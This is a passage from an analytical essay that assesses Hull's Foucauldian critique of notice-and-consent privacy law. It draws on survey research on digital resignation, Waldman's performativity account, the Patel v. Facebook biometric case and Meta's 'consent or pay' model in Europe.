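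*The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) turned the survey's idea into a theory of digital resignation, the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. *Data disaffection* (Grover, Widera and Ananny, 2025) describes people's acceptance that data collection is inevitable as a feeling that social structures cultivate.

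These theories suggest that consent could shape people by teaching them that refusal is pointless. That would also be subjectification, but it would produce a different person from the neoliberal subject Hull describes, who keeps managing her risks and blames herself when things go wrong. A resigned user has stopped trying and may well blame the company. A survey could help tell the two apart by asking people whose fault it was when their data leaked.

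These findings don't undermine the claim about policymakers, because a resigned click supports the market story just as well as an eager one does. Turow and colleagues quote a 2014 Yahoo report that online Americans "demonstrate a willingness to share information", and argue that marketers use such claims to justify data collection to policymakers. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* extends the criticism to academic research, arguing that treating disclosure as proof of indifference gives companies licence to act against consumers' interests. Hull's own evidence is thin. He describes the story and refers to Cohen, but does not show that the story changed any regulator's decision.

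### Does a useful effect explain a practice?

Even if consent has the effects Hull describes, he would still need to show that they explain why the law keeps it. Foucault faced a similar problem in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), his history of the prison. Since the early nineteenth century, critics had complained that prisons did not reduce crime and turned first offenders into habitual ones, and reformers had answered by proposing better prisons. Foucault asked what purpose this failure served. He argued that prisons produce delinquents, a separate and familiar group of offenders whom the police can watch and use as informers. Hull cites the book but does not draw the parallel, even though Solove's complaint that each failure of self-management leads to calls for more of it closely matches the history of prison reform.

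In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster criticised Foucault's account of the prison. An institution may benefit someone without existing for that reason. Elster thinks a benefit explains why a practice persists only if some mechanism causes the benefit to sustain the practice. In biology, natural selection is such a mechanism, because animals with useful traits leave more offspring. Social theorists often assume such a mechanism without identifying it.

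One possible mechanism for Hull's theory is corporate lobbying. Companies profit from personal data, so they tell legislators that users are happy to trade it, and legislators keep the consent model. This is plausible, but it would work even if no user had ever changed her view of herself. Another possible mechanism is demand from users. Once they have learned to think of privacy as individual control, they demand more control, and regulators respond with more consent requirements, so the shaping of users would help explain the law. The finding that 84% wanted control suggests that this demand exists, but Hull gives no evidence that it influenced regulators.

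Foucault's essay offers a reply to Elster. Foucault proposes to start with how people exercise power, before asking what power is or where it comes from. This requires establishing concretely what those who act on others want, what means they use and which institutions they work through. Such details could supply the mechanism Elster asks for. Hull provides some of them for companies, which want data they can sell and use defaults to get it, but he says little about the officials who keep consent in the law. The reply is enough if Hull only means to describe what consent does to people, but in his abstract he also asks why self-management is so prominent in law and regulation.

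In Boston Review, the law professor William Simon makes a different complaint about privacy scholars, naming Cohen but not Hull. He thinks Foucault's idea of power is "so vague and sinister" that it can make almost any social influence seem creepy. But people influence one another all the time, often for the better. Simon cites Jane Jacobs, a writer on cities, who thought that being seen by strangers on the street makes people feel safe enough to try new things. His point also applies to Hull's argument. Strict privacy laws would shape people too, perhaps into citizens who expect the state to protect them, so Hull cannot object to consent merely because it shapes its users.

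Foucault would probably agree. He writes that a society without power relations "can only be an abstraction", and that this makes it more important to work out which ones to change. Hull wants to change this one because the consent model hides privacy's value to other people and obscures who profits from personal data, and neither reason depends on Foucault. Simon also dislikes the ideal of individual control over information, but his conclusion is nearly the opposite of Hull's. He would like patients to contribute anonymised treatment records to a common pool for medical research.

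## How Hull and other privacy scholars have used the argument

Hull's paper combines a familiar claim, that consent fails to protect privacy, with a more unusual one, that asking for consent shapes the people who give it. Turow and his colleagues cited the 2014 draft for the first claim without taking a position on the second, and Susser did the same with the published version. Hull uses the paper in much the same way in *The Death of the Data Subject* (2021), where he cites it in a footnote on the problems with notice and consent, alongside work by Solove, Strandburg and others.

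### Habits of users and habits of lawmakers

In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, the law professor Waldman (2022) takes up the claim about shaping people. American lawmakers had introduced more than fifty proposals for comprehensive privacy laws within a few years, and he begins by asking why most looked alike when they came from a divided Congress and from states with very different politics. They gave people rights over their data and required companies to run internal compliance programmes. Waldman counts 25 laws and bills with a right to see one's data, 25 with a right to have it deleted and 23 with a right to opt out of tracking. Some relied on consent even more heavily than older laws. Two Arizona bills would have let companies avoid all restrictions on processing adults' data if those adults consented.

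Waldman explains the similarity by arguing that privacy law is performative, an idea he takes from the philosophers J. L. Austin and Judith Butler. People can create a social category by repeatedly acting it out, as Butler argued about gender. When a company appoints a privacy officer or a user clicks "agree", each is doing what they think privacy law involves. After enough repetitions, they find it hard to imagine the law involving anything else.

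Waldman relies on Hull for the part of this theory that concerns users, and quotes a passage from *The Use of Pleasure* that Hull had also quoted. He reads Hull as showing that routine clicking has "inured us into thinking that privacy self-management is privacy law". Hull mostly argued that users come to believe that normal people want less privacy and that each person's information is theirs to trade, whereas Waldman argues that they come to believe the law leaves them to protect their own privacy. Waldman's claim is easier to reconcile with the surveys, since someone who resents every trade she makes can still believe that the law works this way. But he offers no more direct evidence than Hull did that clicking causes the belief.

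His evidence about companies and regulators is much better, and it covers some of what Hull left out. Mark Zuckerberg said "control" 49 times in one Senate hearing when describing Facebook's work on privacy. Between 2015 and 2020, industry executives described privacy as control in every one of more than fifteen hearings before the Senate Commerce Committee. Regulators also turned company practices into legal requirements. In 2011 Google agreed with the FTC to set up a "comprehensive privacy program" and have outsiders assess it every two years. Such terms became standard in FTC settlements, and ten of the proposed laws included some version of them.

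The assessments could rest on very little evidence. Google's assessor concluded that the company's privacy programme met the FTC's requirements and attached only Google's own description of the programme as proof. Yet when members of the public asked for tougher audits of Facebook in 2012, the FTC replied that the assessments would be an important means of monitoring the company. If repeated practice shapes anyone's idea of privacy law, it seems more likely to influence the officials and compliance staff who deal with the law every day than users who click past privacy notices.

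Other explanations could account for the similar bills. The rights to see and delete one's data already appeared in the 1973 federal report, long before websites had consent buttons, so legislators could have copied them from there. They could also have copied Europe, as the law professor Anu Bradford's work would suggest. Waldman repeats the objection that Europe had had a privacy directive since 1995 without prompting Congress to act. A similar objection applies to his own theory, because consent buttons had also been around for decades when the wave of bills began. Habit might explain the bills' form, but something else has to explain their timing.

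### Similar arguments from other starting points

The sociologist Sami Coll came close to Hull's conclusion a year earlier, in *Power, Knowledge, and the Subjects of Privacy* (2014), which Hull does not cite. Coll argued that privacy, usually seen as a defence against surveillance, can also help it. A person who understands privacy as control over her own data takes on the job of managing its release, which benefits the organisations that collect it. Coll and Hull both began from Foucault's idea that power works by forming subjects, so their agreement only modestly supports either argument.

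Goldenfein and McGuigan (2023), in *Managed Sovereigns*, start from online advertising. They argue that privacy law assumes the person consenting is a rational consumer who has weighed what she gives up against what she gets. Once she agrees, the platform treats her as a "user", a collection of patterns and probabilities that it tries to steer towards profitable behaviour. Her supposedly free choice justifies collecting the data, which the platform then uses to influence her later choices.

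Advertisers had described people in these two ways long before the internet. In 1971 a vice president of the agency J. Walter Thompson told the FTC that "consumers are not sheep who loyally do as they are told". But agencies promised their clients that they could steer consumers towards almost anything. Psychologists had been helping advertisers since the 1890s, and one, Walter Dill Scott, encouraged the industry to think of consumers as suggestible.

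The two descriptions do not always conflict, because rational people can be very predictable. A rational shopper offered the same book at two prices will buy the cheaper copy, and a bookseller who counts on this has not manipulated her. The descriptions conflict when a platform profits from her lapses, for example by making an offer when she is tired and likely to give in. Goldenfein and McGuigan acknowledge that prediction and influence may work less well than promoters suggest, and that many advertisers still rely on ordinary demographic categories.

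Goldenfein and McGuigan argue that platforms set many of the limits on the time and information people have when they make choices, starting with the design of the consent screen. They are replying to the possible defence that people have bounded rationality, meaning that they choose as sensibly as they can within such limits. The two scholars also think that consumer protection law has helped the industry by adopting behavioural economics, because regulators can prohibit particular tricks while still treating the market as the right way to govern personal data. Hull had made a similar complaint about nudges.

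Goldenfein and McGuigan assume less about users than Hull does. In their account, the law only has to treat a user as a rational consumer at the moment she consents, and the platform can then collect her data however she thinks of herself. They also say they are not accusing regulators of being dupes or conspirators. They explain how two inconsistent pictures of people serve the platforms, but leave open how those pictures spread among business, social science and law.

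### Bound by the contract but unable to sue

By 2021 Hull was also arguing that companies put "data subjects", the European legal term for the people whom data is about, in inconsistent positions. Companies treat a user as a responsible adult who made a binding agreement when they want to enforce their terms of service, but when she sues over her data, they argue that she has suffered no injury a court can recognise.

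The agreement barely resembles a traditional contract. Hull cites the law professors Robin Kar and Margaret Jane Radin, who call such terms "pseudo-contract". He finds it bizarre to imagine someone reading pages of them aloud to a customer who wants to buy a 99-cent song. Many terms also send disputes to private arbitration, often before an arbitrator the company picks, and prevent users from bringing claims as a group.

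The US Supreme Court has supported such clauses. Judges ordinarily interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), an employment case, the Court refused to use that principle to read an ambiguous arbitration clause as permitting group arbitration. Hull sees a double standard, because a consumer can agree to arbitration with a click, while a court will hold that a company agreed to group arbitration only if its agreement was unambiguous.

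A user who does reach a federal court must show that she has standing, which means that the company caused her a concrete injury the court could remedy. Victims of data breaches often struggle to show this because many judges consider their injuries too distant or speculative.

### The Illinois case against Facebook

Hull tests his argument on *Patel v. Facebook*, which a group of Illinois users brought under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The Act requires companies to notify people and get their consent before collecting data such as fingerprints and scans of face geometry. It was the only state law of its kind that let individuals sue. Facebook's photo-tagging software measured features of each face in a photo, such as the distance between the eyes, and compared the measurements with stored templates of its users' faces to suggest whom to tag. The plaintiffs complained that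 Facebook had never asked for their consent.

Facebook first argued that the plaintiffs had no concrete injury, citing *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), in which the Supreme Court had remarked that publishing someone's wrong zip code would hardly harm them. The Illinois Supreme Court had rejected a similar defence from the Six Flags amusement park, which had taken a boy named Alexander Rosenbach's thumbprint for a season pass without the required notice and consent. The court held that losing control of his biometric data was a real injury in itself.

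That ruling left open who could sue in federal court, a question the federal appeals court decided in 2019 by considering what Facebook could do with a face template. The company could find the same person in any of the hundreds of millions of photos uploaded each day, and work out where she had been and with whom. Someone might also use the template to identify her from a street camera or unlock her phone. The court compared this with invasions of privacy that judges had long recognised, and let the case proceed.

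Facebook also denied that its software did what the Act regulated. It said the program had learned for itself how to tell faces apart, by criteria nobody knew, and had "no express dependency on human facial features at all". Hull interprets this defence using a distinction from the philosophy of mind between recognising a face as a function, such as matching a photo to a name, and the experience people have when they recognise someone. He thinks Facebook was claiming that only the experience counts, in which case no software could break the law.

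This reading seems uncharitable. The trial court described the dispute as being about whether the software scanned the geometry of faces, and a program could do that or not without having any experiences. Hull has a better reply to Facebook in the same passage. He argues that the Act exists to protect people from those who collect their biometric data, so a court should look at what the software does to those people rather than how closely it resembles a human observer.

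Finally, Facebook opposed letting the users sue as a class, because the total damages could be enormous. The appeals court found nothing in the Act suggesting that legislators wanted to avoid large awards. Class status mattered because few people would hire a lawyer to pursue $1,000, the sum the Act sets for a negligent violation. After the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Facebook agreed in January 2020 to pay $550 million, and it raised the offer to $650 million when the trial judge doubted that this was enough.

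Facebook could take both of the positions Hull describes without contradicting itself, because someone can be party to a contract and still suffer no injury when the other side breaks a rule. Hull's point about the combined effect is stronger. If companies won every such argument, users would be bound by the terms of service but have almost no way to enforce their own rights.

The result is awkward for Hull's 2015 paper, because the Illinois Act is a notice-and-consent law. Unlike the usual American model, it requires people to opt in and lets them enforce the law themselves. In November 2021 Facebook announced it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion templates, though it cited public concern and unclear regulation. Perhaps consent protects people better when they can enforce it and a violation can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars.

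Hull calls the Illinois Act "a modest initial step" and doubts that such victories will last. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's files had wrongly suggested that some people were terrorists. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that people whose files the agency had not sent to anyone lacked standing to sue, and compared the files to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. A judge might view a face template that never leaves Facebook's servers in much the same way. But the ruling applies to federal courts, and Hull expects it could send cases under the Illinois Act back to state courts, where the Rosenbach decision favours the plaintiffs.

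### What Hull changed

In 2015 Hull described one economic subject, a consumer who regards her information as a possession to trade. In 2021 he discussed *Dinerstein v. Google*, a case that suggests the law gives this view little support. A hospital had given Google a patient's health data. The court accepted that the patient had standing, but dismissed his case because he had no legal interest in the data that would entitle him to relief. Yet it also found that the data could plausibly count as the hospital's payment for a licence to use Google's predictive models.

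Hull also pays more attention to personalisation. Google warns people who turn off personalised advertising that they will no longer see ads that interest them, as if the system were working for them. But the system may classify people in ways that have little to do with what they consider distinctive about themselves. Some music services, for example, distinguish listeners by how much time they spend on the site. A platform can also recommend whatever earns it the most money. Hull thinks the appeal to users' individuality keeps them from noticing this. As in the earlier paper, companies shape how people see themselves, but here they flatter people as individuals with unique tastes rather than treating them as anxious managers of risk.

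Hull's account of consent has moved closer to the survey evidence. In 2021, citing Draper and Turow, he writes that consumers can tell the game is rigged and become resigned, and that others then use this resignation as evidence that they traded their privacy freely. This version does not require users to believe in the trade, because the terms bind them anyway. It also makes Foucault less important, because if contract law and the rules of standing can explain the user's weak position, we do not need a theory of ethical self-formation to do so.

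The change leads Hull to more specific remedies. In 2015 he had called for dismantling the idea that privacy is a matter of individual control. He now suggests restricting what companies may do with credit reports and other private information, using antitrust law or data portability against dominant platforms, and requiring audits of algorithms that may discriminate. He does not assess these proposals individually, but all of them would protect a user who never reads a privacy policy or goes to court.

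### Does the argument apply in Europe?

In 2015, Hull suspected that Europe shared some of America's problems. He acknowledged that European law contained substantive privacy rules, but cited two legal scholars, Bert-Jaap Koops and Peter Blume, who were sceptical of the draft GDPR. Koops thought the draft relied too much on consent and was so complex that companies would see privacy as a set of compliance hoops. Hull also read both scholars as warning that the regulation would create myths, making people feel better protected and more powerful than they were. This would support his claim that consent fails and misleads people about that failure, but it would not show that Europeans had come to regard their data as something to sell. Consent also has a smaller place in the final law than in the American model because, as Waldman notes, it is only one of six legal grounds for processing data.

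Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since introduced a choice in Europe that matches Hull's theory much more closely, because it puts an explicit price on privacy. In November 2023 it began asking EU users either to pay a monthly subscription for Facebook and Instagram without ads or to consent to personalised ads. Critics called the offer "consent or pay".

European regulators objected to such offers. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded in an opinion that large platforms would usually fail to obtain valid consent if they gave users only these two options, and that personal data is not a tradeable commodity. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, for not offering an equivalent service that used less personal data. In December 2025 the Commission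 announced that Meta would let users choose between fully personalised advertising and advertising that used less of their data.

Regulators rejected the market view of privacy more openly than Hull's theory would suggest. But their remedy was another option on the consent screen, and each user still has to choose.
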